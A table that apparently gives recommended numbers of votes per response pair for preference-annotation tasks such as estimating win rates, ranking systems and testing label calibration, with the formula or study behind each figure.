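| Estimate a win rate or another average | 1 if pairs are free; about 3 if a pair costs five votes | Budget formula, with all values of p equally common |
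| Train a model that pools similar pairs | 1, on as many pairs as possible | Li and colleagues, with AI votes; linearity of the loss |
| Rank systems by average quality | 1, with the work spread over many people | Riley and colleagues; Dorner and Hardt |
| Choose a pseudo-count for shrinkage | 2, on about 1,000 pairs | Sampling error of the agreement rate |
| Test whether a label is calibrated | 1 more than the label uses, on about 2,000 pairs with that label | Sampling error of held-out votes |
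| Rank pairs by how much they divide people | 10 to 20 | Kohli, on sentence pairs |
| Compare models by total variation | More than 10; 40 to 240 in simulations | Pandita, Korn and colleagues |
| Estimate p for one pair to within 0.1 | About 35 if p is 0.9; 96 if p is 0.5 | Sampling error of a vote share |
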